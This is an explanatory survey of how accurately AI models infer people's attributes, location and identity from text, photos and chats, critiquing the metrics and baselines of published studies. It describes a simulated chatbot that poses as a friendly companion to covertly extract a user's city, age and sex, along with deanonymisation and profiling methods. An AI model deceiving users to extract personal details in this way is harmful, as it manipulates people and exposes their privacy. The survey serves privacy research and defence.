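# Measured and claimed accuracy of AI inference of personal attributes, identity and location

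## How these inferences are made and scored

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can guess facts about people that those people never stated, which researchers call attribute inference. A model may name a writer's city, age and sex from a few dozen forum comments. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can do much the same with a photograph. It can often also use what the photograph shows to estimate where it was taken, which is called geolocation. Deanonymisation is linking an anonymous or pseudonymous account to a named person or to another of that person's accounts.

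People tried to infer personal attributes from text before language models existed. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) describes an older research field, author profiling, whose yearly contest, PAN, had teams write programs to predict writers' gender and age, mostly from tweets. Those programs needed a set of labelled examples for each trait. A general-purpose language model needs none, so trying now takes little effort, and strong claims have followed. The best known, from the same paper, is 85% accuracy across eight personal attributes. Whether 85% is a lot depends on what counted as a right answer, where the right answers came from, and how well a simple guess would have done on the same people.

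### From a comment to a guess

In one example, a Reddit user in a thread about commuting complains about a nasty intersection and says they "always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". A hook turn is a right turn that a driver starts from the left-hand side of the road, to keep out of the way of trams. The user doesn't mention a city, but GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, guessed Melbourne, explaining that drivers there in particular use hook turns. The guess could still be wrong, because hook turns exist elsewhere (scooter riders make them in Taiwan) and people commute through cities they don't live in.

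Staab and colleagues pasted all of one user's comments, with their dates, into a fixed prompt. The prompt told the model to go through the evidence step by step for each attribute and give its three best guesses in order. The model chose from two options for sex, four for relationship status and five bands for income. It answered in its own words for city of residence, place of birth and occupation.

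These inferences usually combine several weak clues. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) analyze a post whose writer complains about traffic at the Industrial Area roundabout, a crowded mall before Maghrib (the sunset prayer), and paying 28 for snacks and karak, a spiced tea. The writer also remembers coming home from school to watch the opening of the 2010 Asian Games. The district, the tea and the prices point to Qatar. Being in school in 2010 puts the writer's age at roughly 28 to 33, and the mention of Maghrib suggests a Muslim. Makhlouf and colleagues also infer that the writer is male, because men there more often stop for karak at the roadside. Unlike the other inferences, this one relies on what is common in a group.

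In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), Radway, Robert and colleagues built Priva-See, an app that collects a phone's contacts, calendar, current location and ten photos. One model drafts inferences from the text and location, and a vision-language model drafts them from the photos. For example, a screenshot of a betting app led to the inference that the phone's owner had bet on an American football game. Another pass then picks the five inferences that look most sensitive, specific and accurate.

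That pass is a form of abstention, or declining to guess. Staab and colleagues asked for three guesses even when the evidence was thin. By contrast, the account-matching system in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) gives each match a confidence score and returns nothing when the score falls below a threshold.

Abstention works only as well as a model's confidence estimates. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tested 12 models on 150 fictional personas and counted the user attributes each model made up. The models that reported the least fabrication tended to fabricate the most (a rank correlation of −0.60, though with so few models the uncertainty interval just reaches zero). Within a single model, self-assessment separated supported claims from fabricated ones moderately well. A confidence threshold can therefore help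 one system drop its worst guesses, but two models that both report 90% confidence may not be comparably accurate.

### What counts as right

Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which a model's first guess is right, and top-3 accuracy is the share in which any of its first three guesses is right. Makhlouf and colleagues give the example of a person in Qatar for whom a model guesses Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain, in that order, which counts as wrong for top-1 and right for top-3. Top-3 accuracy makes sense for an investigator who can follow up three leads, but it means little for an attribute with few options. Three guesses cover three of the four relationship statuses, and a model that lists both sexes is always right.

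Both papers count an age as correct if it is within five years of the true one. Where the true answer and the guess are both ranges, Staab and colleagues divide the overlap by the length of the shorter range and require at least 0.75. If the truth is 25–35, a guess of 28–33 passes because all five of its years overlap, while a guess of 30–40 fails because only five of its ten years do. For free text, a guess of "Ohio" for someone in Cleveland gets the label "less precise". Staab and colleagues leave such answers out of their headline score, while Makhlouf and colleagues give them half a point, so the two papers' location figures are on different scales, even though the second team reused the first team's test examples.

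Accuracy is a suitable measure for a system that always answers. For a system that may abstain, precision and recall are more useful. Precision is the share of its guesses that are right, and recall is the share of answerable cases it gets right. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 338 users of the forum Hacker News with an AI agent that searches the web, not the matching system with the confidence threshold. The agent named the right person 226 times, named a wrong one 25 times and abstained 86 times (the published counts fall one short of the total). Its precision was 226 out of 251, or 90%, and its recall was 226 out of 338, or 67%. The agent has no threshold to adjust, so the test yields only this one pair of figures. In a system with a confidence score, a stricter threshold can raise precision but lower recall, because it turns some wrong guesses and some right ones into abstentions.

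Precision and coverage can each mislead when reported alone. A system may have perfect precision but answer for only three people in a thousand. In *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, Francis and Wagner (2025) worry more about the reverse, an attack that looks harmless on average but can make near-certain inferences about a few people. They cite the attack on Netflix's anonymised film ratings, which reached very high confidence for only 2 of 50 targets.

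Geolocation researchers score a guess by its distance from the photograph's true coordinates rather than as right or wrong. They report the share of guesses that fall within each of five distance limits, which *Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats as standard. The right-hand column below shows the scores that *GeoSearch* (2026) lists for an earlier system, GeoRanker, on a public test set.

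| Limit | Usual name | A guess that passes, for a photo taken in central Melbourne | GeoRanker's guesses within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | Street | A corner a few blocks away | 19% |
| 25 km | City | A suburb 20 km out | 45% |
| 200 km | Region | Geelong, about 65 km away | 61% |
| 750 km | Country | Sydney, about 710 km away | 76% |
| 2,500 km | Continent | Brisbane, about 1,400 km away | 89% |

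The same set of guesses can therefore be correctly described as "19% accurate" or "89% accurate", depending on the distance allowed. The level names are also loose, because each level is a distance limit. A guess of Perth for a photograph of Melbourne fails even at continent level, since the cities are some 2,700 km apart, while a guess of Brussels for a photograph of Paris passes at country level.

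All of these scores need a baseline, the score of a trivial method on the same cases. *GeoContext* (2026) gave each model a photograph and a reference point near the true location, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 1 km and more specific than city level. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 40% when the reference point was 0.5 to 1.5 km from the true location and 17% when it was 3 to 6 km away. Part of that gap requires no skill with images, because a model that only repeats a nearby reference point will often be within 1 km.

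### Why a city and a two-way trait do not average

A single accuracy score across several attributes can hide large differences between systems. Random guessing gets a person's sex right half the time but almost never gets their city right. Suppose two systems each guess the sex and city of 100 people. The first gets 95 sexes and 45 cities right, and the second gets 55 sexes and 85 cities right. Both score 140 out of 200, or 70%. The second is barely better than chance on sex, but it is much more dangerous when used to find someone. Knowing a writer's sex halves the number of people they could be, while knowing they live in a city of 100,000 in a country of 50 million divides it by 500.

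The average also depends on the mix of questions. Adding more people whose sex is the only thing to guess raises the first system's score, even though the system is unchanged. The 85% figure has this weakness because Staab and colleagues pool all their labels, about a quarter of which are for sex. The plain mean over the eight attributes is nearer 81%. Papers can avoid this problem by reporting each attribute separately, with its own baseline.

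### Rare traits

If 1% of people have a trait, such as a medical condition, a detector that flags 90% of those who have it and clears 90% of those who don't will be wrong about most of the people it flags. Among 10,000 people, it would flag 90 of the 100 with the trait and 990 of the 9,900 without it. Only 90 of the 1,080 people flagged, about 8%, would have the trait.

If p is the base rate (how common the trait is), s the share of holders the detector catches and c the share of non-holders it clears, then

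precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

The same detector has a precision of 50% when one person in ten has the trait and 90% when half do. A test set with equal numbers of people with and without the trait therefore gives a higher precision than the detector would have in a general population where the trait is less common. Accuracy is also misleading. The detector classifies 90% of the 10,000 people correctly, while a program that always answers "no" classifies 99% correctly. For half of its flags to be correct at a base rate of 1%, the detector would have to correctly classify about 99.1% of the people without the trait.

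The detector can still be useful, because a person it flags is about eight times as likely as a random person to have the condition. That may be enough for an advertiser, but it is far from enough to accuse someone. The same arithmetic applies to account matching. Lermen and colleagues note that most guesses will be false if the person probably isn't among the candidates.

### A person or a population

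Francis and Wagner imagine an attack that uses a table of professions to predict a person's sex with 98% accuracy. If the targets are construction workers, 98% of whom are men, the attack can achieve this by always answering "male", which reveals nothing about any particular worker. Its accuracy looks alarming against a 50% baseline, but the proper baseline is also 98%.

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, compared published attacks with imputation, which means filling a blank in a record from the patterns in other records. These attacks have a narrower aim than inferring attributes from someone's posts. The attacker holds part of a person's record, such as a hospital stay with the ethnicity missing, and can query a model trained on the complete records. The imputer knows the same general statistics but has no access to the model. Jayaraman and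 Evans used about 925,000 Texas hospital records and 1.7 million US census records, and trained each target model on 50,000 of them.

Jayaraman and Evans also scored a method they call silly, which always guesses the most common value. In three of the four settings, it beat three of the four attacks: one by Yeom and colleagues, Jayaraman and Evans's strengthened version of that attack, and one by Mehnaz and colleagues. For ethnicity in the hospital data, it was right 72% of the time, while the three attacks were right 58% to 64% of the time. The fourth attack did beat it, but that attack used imputation and did only slightly better than imputation alone.

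Always guessing the majority group can give high average accuracy, so a harder test was to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic out of 10,000. Random picks would be right 28% of the time. An imputer with 5,000 records from the same population was right 62% of the time, while an attacker who relied only on the model's answers did no better than random. With only 50 records to learn from, the imputer was right 24% of the time, but attackers who could inspect the model's internal activations were still right about half the time.

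Jayaraman and Evans found about 39 patients per run whom imputation missed but the internal attack exposed. When they deleted these patients from the training data and trained the model again, about 23 were still exposed, so withholding their own records would not have protected them. Even what the internal attack revealed beyond imputation was therefore mostly knowledge about the population. Jayaraman and Evans add that whether an inference comes from a person's own record or from the population makes no difference to the person harmed, though it matters a good deal for choosing a remedy.

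Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) responded in defense of the attacks in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*. They argue that an average over a whole dataset hides groups for whom an attack works very well, and that imputation looks strong only when the imputer's data come from the same population as the targets, which they seldom do in practice. Jayaraman and Evans's figures give the second point some support. An imputer with 5,000 records from the Texas hospitals with the fewest patients, where a smaller share of patients is Hispanic, got 44% of its 100 picks right, against 62% with records from the same population as the targets. But an imputer with 5,000 records from the busiest hospitals did about as well (63%), and in the census data, using either mismatched source made little difference at that size.

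According to Francis and Wagner, the Census Bureau's John Abowd argued in 2021 that an attacker could recover people's race and ethnicity from the published 2010 US census tables. Francis then got better precision and recall by assigning everyone the majority group of their block. In 2023 the Bureau's researchers excluded those majority cases and still reached 95% precision for 0.3% of the population. Francis's result undercut Abowd's broad claim, but the Bureau's later result showed that a small group was still exposed.

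Language models can guess personal attributes partly from patterns in the population. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few census fields about a person, such as area, income and occupation, and asked it to predict another. With no training examples, it beat always guessing the most common value on every attribute they tried, and for birthplace, income and sex it nearly matched a classifier trained on about 100,000 records. So when such a model guesses a Reddit user's income, it relies partly on the comments and partly on what people of that age in that city usually earn. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) makes the general point that a privacy result should measure the extra signal beyond how predictable the trait already was. For posts, that would mean scoring the model once with only the person's known attributes and once with the text added.

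The hook turn is evidence about one writer. In one of Priva-See's inferences, by contrast, the model gave a neighbourhood's voting history as a reason to call the phone's owner a likely Democrat, and that reason would apply equally to every neighbour. Such a guess may be right most of the time, but it is wrong for people who differ from those around them.

### Where the right answers come from

Researchers score each guess against an answer called the ground truth, which may be a verified fact, the person's own report or another person's guess.

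Verified facts include the coordinates that a camera stored with a photograph, or a LinkedIn page that a Hacker News user linked from their own profile. Only verified facts can show that a guess is true of the world. Lermen and colleagues stripped the links out of such profiles before testing, but they concede that people who publish the link probably cared little about anonymity, so recall on them is likely higher than it would be for other people. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still carry over, because a well-calibrated attacker will abstain on harder profiles. That argument depends heavily on the attacker being well calibrated. Answers are also certain when the people are invented. The 525 synthetic examples that Staab and colleagues released, and that Makhlouf and colleagues reused, come from a model playing a character with a set age, city and job. A score on them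 measures how well one model recovers the details that another wrote in.

Self-report can check inferences about facts that no public record holds, such as religion or mental health. Radway and colleagues had 465 participants each rate five inferences that Priva-See made about them. The participants called 48.8% accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate and 30.9% inaccurate to some degree. But people judge a finished statement more leniently than they would if they had written down their own answer first. "You are a homeowner with a moderate to high income" in a suburb, "likely with dependents", fits millions of Americans, and 23.9% of the inferences concerned the user "or someone close to them". Showing participants some inferences drawn from a stranger's phone would reveal how often they accept statements that aren't about them. The 48.8% also measures precision but not recall, because Priva-See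 chose what to guess about. Radway and colleagues compare it with the 24.4% that an earlier study found for data brokers on age and gender, but the brokers could not choose which attributes to guess.

The labels behind the 85% figure are other people's guesses. Staab and colleagues read 520 Reddit profiles, guessed each user's attributes, rated their own certainty from 1 to 5, and kept the 1,066 labels that they rated 3 or higher. Where two of them labelled the same profiles, they agreed on 222 of 246 attributes. A high score against these labels shows that a model can match a careful reader, at about a hundredth of the cost by their estimate, but not that its inferences are true. If the reader and the model both mistake a man for a woman because he writes about knitting, the test counts the model's answer as correct. The test also leaves out attributes that the readers could not guess, so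 a model gets no credit for inferring them correctly and no penalty for making them up.

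## Personal attributes inferred from written text

In 2023, Staab and colleagues tested nine language models on Reddit profiles, and GPT-4 came first with a score of 85%. One of its first three guesses matched the label 95.2% of the time. The researchers concluded that models could now profile people at scale with near-human accuracy, and warned that inferred attributes could help to identify a writer. *Beyond Data Privacy*, a survey by Du, Li and colleagues (2025), repeats the warning that an attacker could tell a model to infer someone's demographics from public posts and then identify that person. How far the Reddit result supports this depends on how many attributes GPT-4 got right per person, which the 85% score doesn't show.

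### The Reddit test

Staab and colleagues began with more than a billion Reddit comments from 2012 to early 2016. They kept only comments from 381 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that seemed likely to reveal personal attributes. They got the list by prompting GPT-4 and then pruned it by hand. It includes city forums such as r/houston, along with r/Mommit, r/divorcedmen and r/cscareerquestions. That left about 1.6 million users, from whom they drew profiles at random for labelling. They told labellers the aim was a set of profiles that contain personal information, at varying levels of difficulty. The 520 people in the final set therefore tended to reveal something about themselves, and a random Reddit user would probably be harder to profile.

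Two of the researchers spent a week labelling the profiles. They could see which subreddit each comment came from and could use a search engine for difficult cases. GPT-4 had neither, which made the test harder for it in this respect. The researchers needed the subreddit name for 51 labels, many of which GPT-4 got right from the text alone. The profiles were also short, averaging 11 comments and capped at roughly four and a half pages of text, so the score may understate how well a model could do with a prolific user's whole history.

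The table gives GPT-4's score for each attribute. The last column gives its correct guesses out of all 520 profiles, including those the readers gave no label or an uncertain one.

| Attribute | Profiles with a scored label | First guess right | Right guesses as a share of all 520 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% | 52.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% | 38.5% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% | 29.0% |
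| Age | 120 | 78.3% | 18.1% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% | 15.0% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% | 10.2% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% | 7.3% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% | 4.8% |

Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible facts. The readers were certain enough about 1,066 of them, and GPT-4's first guess matched 912. Its confirmed correct guesses therefore cover about 22% of the possible facts, or fewer than two per person. The true share is surely higher, because nobody scored GPT-4's guesses about the other 3,094, and some would have been right.

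Staab and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's 2002 finding that a few attributes, such as location, sex and date of birth, single out half of the US population. At most 120 of the 520 profiles have scored labels for location, sex and age together. For those, the test accepts an age within five years, and a ten-year window contains about 3,650 possible dates of birth. An inferred profile of this kind can narrow a search a great deal, but it is much less specific than Sweeney's combination.

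The 95.2% top-3 accuracy includes 279 labels for sex, which a model could not get wrong if it listed both sexes. If all of them counted as right, top-3 accuracy on the other attributes would be about 93.5%. Leaving out sex lowers first-guess accuracy more, to 81%. Three random guesses would also include the right income band 60% of the time and the right education level half the time. Top-3 accuracy is most informative for location, birthplace and occupation, where the model had to produce its own answer.

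### What the model had to work out

The readers also graded how hard each fact was to extract, from 1 to 5. Staab and colleagues note that the models' accuracy generally fell as the grade rose, which suggests that the same cases are hard for both people and models. The grades also show how much deduction the test required.

| Difficulty | Example from the grading instructions | Scored labels, all attributes | GPT-4 right, five attributes | GPT-4 right after masking |
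|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I am 19 years old" | 303 | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | "My wife and I are having our second child in April" | 531 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | Finishing high school five years ago | 174 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | Eating ice at a named local spot | 42 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 | A street corner, which might be in several cities | 16 | 69.2% | 61.5% |

In 28% of the scored cases, the writer had stated the fact outright, so the model didn't need to infer it in the usual sense. Grades 1 and 2 make up 78% of the labels, while grades 4 and 5, where the readers had to search the web, make up only 5%. The 85% figure therefore mostly measures careful reading of things that people more or less said, and it is weak evidence about what a model can extract from someone who has been discreet. This may matter less for privacy than it seems, because a stalker can use a person's city whether a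 model deduced it or found it in an old comment.

GPT-4 did well on the few hard cases. On location, age, occupation, birthplace and income, it was right more often at grade 4 than at grade 3. Staab and colleagues explain that grade 4 often requires local knowledge, such as where people sell a certain drink, and that GPT-4 already had much of it. Grade 5 had only 13 labels for these attributes, and GPT-4 got 9 of them right.

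Staab and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 had memorised the comments, since models often train on public Reddit text from those years. They took the 720 comments of at least 100 tokens (the word pieces that models read), showed each model the opening and asked for the next 50 tokens. The close matches were two well-known jokes, thirteen web addresses and a few other widely copied passages. They could not run this check on Anthropic's Claude models, and the 720 comments are only 12% of the total. Memorisation still probably explains little of the score, because there were few close matches and the main prompt contained no usernames. A model that remembered one comment would also have had to connect it with the writer's other posts.

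Doubts about the labels are only partly resolved. GPT-4's first guess matched 92.7% of the 222 labels that two readers agreed on, so some of its apparent errors are probably disputes about the label. But facts that two readers agree on are also likely to be easier to infer.

### Masking the clues

Staab and colleagues tested whether masking personal details in comments protects users' privacy. They ran every comment through a commercial Microsoft Azure tool, which replaced locations, organisations, dates, ages, amounts of money and words such as "husband" with asterisks when it detected them with at least 40% confidence. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Across all five attributes, it fell from about 81% to about 54%, with each grade weighted by its number of labels.

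As expected, masking helped most where people had stated the fact, and less at grades 2 and 3. The drop of 8 points at grade 5 is a single label, so it is weak evidence about hard cases. More surprisingly, GPT-4 still got 44% of grade 1 right, although the tool should have removed the statement itself. Slang, other comments and words the tool missed could all explain this. The tool may also have leaked information by replacing each word with as many asterisks as it had letters. Seven asterisks, for example, could stand for Houston or Chicago but not Boston.

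### A chatbot that asks questions

A model that reads existing comments is limited to what they contain, but a chatbot can steer a conversation towards personal details. Staab and colleagues simulated this with two copies of GPT-4. One posed as a friendly companion while trying to learn the user's city, age and sex. The other played an invented user and was instructed not to reveal these details. In one conversation, the invented user was a 31-year-old programmer in Zurich. The chatbot pretended to live in Toronto and chatted about winter, and the user mentioned Alpine peaks, fondue and gluhwein at the Christmas markets. The chatbot also took clearing snow from a driveway as a hint that the user was a man.

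Over 224 conversations with 20 invented users, the chatbot's first guess was right 59.2% of the time. It got 60.3% on location, 49.6% on age and 67.9% on sex, which is 26 to 30 points below GPT-4's scores for the same attributes on the Reddit profiles, although Staab and colleagues describe the results as similar. For sex, it did only moderately better than a coin toss. The chatbot's results are closer to GPT-4's 69% on the hardest Reddit comments, which Staab and colleagues used as examples for the invented users, but that figure is based on 13 labels.

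The simulation shows that a chatbot can pursue a hidden goal through ordinary small talk, but it doesn't measure how much real people would reveal. GPT-4 playing a guarded user may give clues that a guarded person would not, while a person who suspects nothing may simply answer the question.

### Writers whose answers are known

Staab and colleagues ran one test using writers' recorded genders instead of guessed labels. The organisers of PAN, a yearly author-profiling contest, supplied the 2018 data, which has 100 tweets per writer and equal numbers of men and women. GPT-4 classified 1,715 of 1,900 writers correctly, or 90%. The best English text-only entry in the contest had reached 82% after training on 3,000 labelled writers, though on a different set of test writers.

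The 90% accuracy on tweets is better evidence than the 97.8% on Reddit. The tweet test was designed to have a 50% baseline, and it scored every writer, including those whose tweets contained no obvious clue. GPT-4 did worse on tweets even though it had far more posts per person. The Reddit test dropped people whose sex the readers could not guess, which alone would raise its score. Differences between the platforms could also account for some of the gap.

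Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, used Reddit comments from the PANDORA collection, linked to each writer's self-declared gender, age, country and Myers-Briggs personality type. They converted more than a million comments into lists of numbers and trained simple classifiers on them, rather than asking a language model to guess.

They scored these classifiers by macro-F1, which averages each group's F1, a combination of precision and recall. They then subtracted the score of a program that always names the most common group. The average gain was 0.25 for predicting whether someone was female, 0.25 for whether they were American, 0.24 for whether they were under 25, and between 0.20 and 0.23 for the personality traits.

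These gains are smaller than they look. If half of the comments are by women, a program that always answers "male" gets a macro-F1 of 0.33, because it scores 0.67 for men and zero for women. A coin toss gets 0.50, which is a gain of 0.17 with no skill. A gain of 0.25 would mean a score of about 0.58, compared with 0.50 for the coin toss. Agarwalla and Sayer also averaged only over combinations of subreddit and trait that had looked promising in earlier rounds. They found that a comment often gives weak evidence about who wrote it, but this does not set an upper limit on what a stronger model could infer from everything a person has posted.

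Some of their results are counterintuitive. Subreddits about feminism did not make gender especially easy to predict, and r/ISTP, a forum for one personality type, was a poor source for predicting personality. Finance forums were good sources, probably because people there describe their own circumstances, sometimes as plainly as "I'm a single male".

### Invented writers and newer models

Staab and colleagues kept the Reddit profiles they studied private to protect the people in them, so later researchers have mostly worked with invented writers. Staab's team released 525 synthetic comments in place of the profiles. GPT-4 scored 73.7% on these comments, and its accuracy fell from 94.7% at grade 1 to 64.7% at grade 5. In 2024 Hanna Yukhymenko and three of the four researchers from the Reddit study released SynthPAI, a larger synthetic dataset of comments written in simulated online threads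 by language-model agents with set ages, jobs and cities.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, ran the same kind of guessing prompt on both synthetic sets. They also collected new Reddit comments and labelled them using the 2023 study's method. The table gives first-guess accuracy on unaltered text.

| Model | 525 synthetic comments | SynthPAI | New Reddit labels |
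|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.7% | 44.9% | 44.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 56.2% | 44.6% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1% | 54.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.6% | 57.1% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 70.6% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 67.5% | 72.9% |

On the 525 comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, did slightly worse than GPT-4o, from 2024, and neither beat the original GPT-4, although GPT-4 had also seen the question that each comment answered. Plausibly, a short comment supports only so much inference, and good models were already near that limit. Models have improved a great deal since Gemini 2.5 Pro, so these scores may not reflect current performance. They suggest that stronger models would do better mainly on longer histories or when they can search the web.

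The Reddit column deserves the least weight. Every score in it is a multiple of 1/70, which implies only 70 labels, so GPT-4o's lead over Gemini is four labels. The labels are also readers' guesses. Accuracy varies widely between attributes, which the averages don't show. On synthetic comments, Llama 2 13B got birthplace right 84% of the time but education only 16%, about what random guessing among the six education options would score.

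Yan and colleagues mainly tested a defence. Their program finds the words that drive a model's guess and asks GPT-4o to rewrite those parts. This cut GPT-4o's own accuracy from 71% to 34% on SynthPAI and from 79% to 30% on the new Reddit labels, a much larger drop than Staab and colleagues got from masking. The remaining accuracy overstates what an attacker can still infer, because some guesses are right by chance. With Llama 2 13B, accuracy fell from 74% to 7% on location but only from 79% to 53% on sex, where guessing at random between two options would score about 50%.

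Another defense adds a short string of odd characters to a comment to make the model refuse to answer. This cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 57% to zero, but accuracy rose again to 34% when the attacker first used GPT-4o to clean suspicious text out of the comment.

### Profiles drawn from people's own chats

Many people now tell chatbots far more about themselves than they would post in public. For *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (Seki, 2026), 15 people in Japan who had paid for ChatGPT for more than six months asked it to profile them. The prompt told ChatGPT to separate facts the user had stated from its own inferences, and to answer "Not applicable" when it could not tell. The participants then rated each answer from 1 (not correct) to 6 (correct).

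Participants rated 72% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's inferences 5 or 6. That figure covers only the inferences made, and the model often declined to infer core facts. It inferred gender for nine of the 15 participants, and seven rated the answer highly (47% of all 15). It inferred place of origin for eight, of whom six rated the answer highly (40%), and family composition for 11, of whom five did (33%).

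ChatGPT never declined to describe someone's personality, values or overall profile, and people gave these descriptions high ratings 73% to 80% of the time. High ratings are easier to get for such descriptions, and, as in the test of the phone app Priva-See, no control measured how many people would accept a description that wasn't about them. Some of the supposed facts were also doubtful. For 10 people, ChatGPT listed a name as one the user had stated, but only six of them rated it 5 or 6.

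Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, measured something close to how often a model's claims about people are invented or overstretched. They had Llama 3.3 70B list lasting facts about 47 users in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and about 30 users from synthetic datasets. Three paid annotators accepted, doubted or rejected each of the 1,983 claims. They marked an additional 22% of claims as doubtful or wrong when the conversations were real than when they were synthetic.

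More than half of the doubtful cases were overgeneralisations, such as deciding that someone is learning French because they once asked for a translation. In 16%, the model had confused the task with the person. For example, it inferred from a fictional cover letter that the user had five years of marketing experience. People often ask chatbots for help with other people's problems, so such errors are probably more common in chats than in forum posts.

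The annotators did not know the users, so they could judge only whether the conversation supported a claim. They also agreed only modestly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Their verdicts still cover a model's unsupported claims, which the Reddit test left out.

Some of these errors can be corrected. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the annotators' verdicts and sent the claims it flagged back to the model for revision. On 250 claims, the share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to more than 90%. A profiler who has the model revise doubtful claims could therefore be considerably more accurate than one who accepts its first answer.

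### When style is the only clue

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested age inference from text that contains almost no information about the writer's age. Three students, a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45, had answered an extra-credit question by hand in a community-college biology exam: "What is happiness? Are you happy?" Each had recorded their own age. The boy wrote formally that happiness has many interpretations and that he was unsure if he was happy. The man wrote that he wanted season tickets to the hockey. Lee chose the set because the boy's style suggests an older writer and the man's suggests a younger one.

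In July 2026 Lee gave six models all three answers and asked them to match each one to an age and gender. Random matching would be right a third of the time. In a separate condition, the models estimated the boy's age without seeing a list of ages. An estimate counted as right if it was within three years or gave a range that included 17.

| Model | All three answers, matching | The boy's answer, matching | The boy's age, no options | Average stated confidence when matching |
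|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 92% | 26% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 71% | 33% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 50% | 17% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 19% | 0% | 73% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 19% | 0% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 10% | 0% | 88% |

The weaker models mostly attributed the boy's answer to the 28-year-old woman. Treating formal prose as a sign of adulthood may well work for most writers, but it fails for a teenager writing for his teacher. Even the best models got much of their matching score from the list of options. Claude Fable 5 picked the right label for the boy in 33 of 36 attempts, but without options it put his age near 17 in only about a quarter of attempts.

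This helps explain why GPT-4 scored 78% for age on Reddit. In 44 of the 120 age cases, the writer had stated their age, and in the rest a reader had found enough evidence to be fairly sure of it. Lee's texts offer only tone and subject matter. The Reddit score therefore does not apply to an anonymous paragraph with no dates, school years or memories.

Small changes to the wording had large effects on some models. When Lee said the answers came from a community-college biology final, Claude Fable 5's matching score dropped from 94% to 69%, perhaps because a college setting makes a 17-year-old seem unlikely. Describing the answers as "a written survey" did not change its score. A reminder that writers adapt their style to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 63% to 84% but did not help the three weakest models.

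The models' stated confidence was little help in identifying correct answers. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, higher confidence went with wrong answers slightly more often than with right ones. Only Claude Fable 5 tended to be more confident in its correct answers, and the link was weak. Keeping only the most confident answers would not improve an investigator's results on this task, and would worsen them with Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o. GPT-5.6 Sol refused to assign any labels in 15 sessions, sometimes explaining that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous sample.

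Lee states that this case study of three texts on one topic in one language cannot show how often models misjudge age in general. The 1,081 sessions don't change that, because they repeat the same question about the same three people. Lee also did not test human judges, who might make the same mistake. The signed originals have been lost, so nobody else can check the ages against them. The study does show that several widely used models will confidently assign an adult age to a teenager's writing, which is a serious problem for anyone who would use them to detect minors.

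### What people expect a model to infer

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 US adults to read four short comments each from SynthPAI and rate how likely a language model was to infer each of eight attributes. The researchers chose comments that each reveal one attribute, according to the dataset. Ratings of "likely" and "very likely" counted as a yes, so someone choosing at random among the five options would spot the revealed attribute 40% of the time.

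Participants were right 48% of the time on average. Their accuracy was highest for location (67%), above 60% for relationship status, and only 21% for occupation. Only 8% got all four comments right, and 14% got none right. Daily chatbot users did no better than people who rarely used chatbots.

Participants also overestimated the models, at least by the dataset's standard. Depending on the attribute, between 5% and 57% of them expected a model to infer something that the comment was not supposed to reveal. They often chose location when the comment revealed a birthplace, which is understandable. They also often chose age when it revealed an occupation, which Wang and colleagues found hard to explain. One of their examples suggests a reason. The official label is "taxi driver", but the writer says that "turning 30 was chill" as well as that people respected the writer more for driving them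 around. A participant who thought that a model could infer the writer's age was surely right, but the scoring counted this as an overestimate. The true rate of overestimation is therefore probably lower than reported. The study also told people that something could be inferred, which would encourage them to look for more.

Wang and colleagues then revealed the attribute and asked participants to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. Participants succeeded 28% of the time, and ChatGPT, given the same instruction, succeeded 50% of the time. Most participants paraphrased, which usually left the clue in place. In the taxi driver's comment, one participant replaced "driving them around" with "gave them rides", and the model still inferred the job. Rewrites that made a detail vaguer worked about two-thirds of the time. One participant replaced the ghost of Munich's Residenz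 palace with a "local ghost story spot", and the model no longer placed the writer in Munich. ChatGPT's rewrite said "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, and the model still inferred the city from those details.

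## Personal attributes inferred from photographs and faces

A photograph often includes things that the person posting it never thought about, such as a tax form on a fridge door or a team's flag on a bedroom wall, whereas people who reword a comment can at least see the words that might give them away. A vision-language model can reason from these objects much as a language model reasons from a mention of hook turns. Other researchers have tried to infer attributes from the face alone, mostly with older systems that convert a face into a list of numbers and look for patterns in them.

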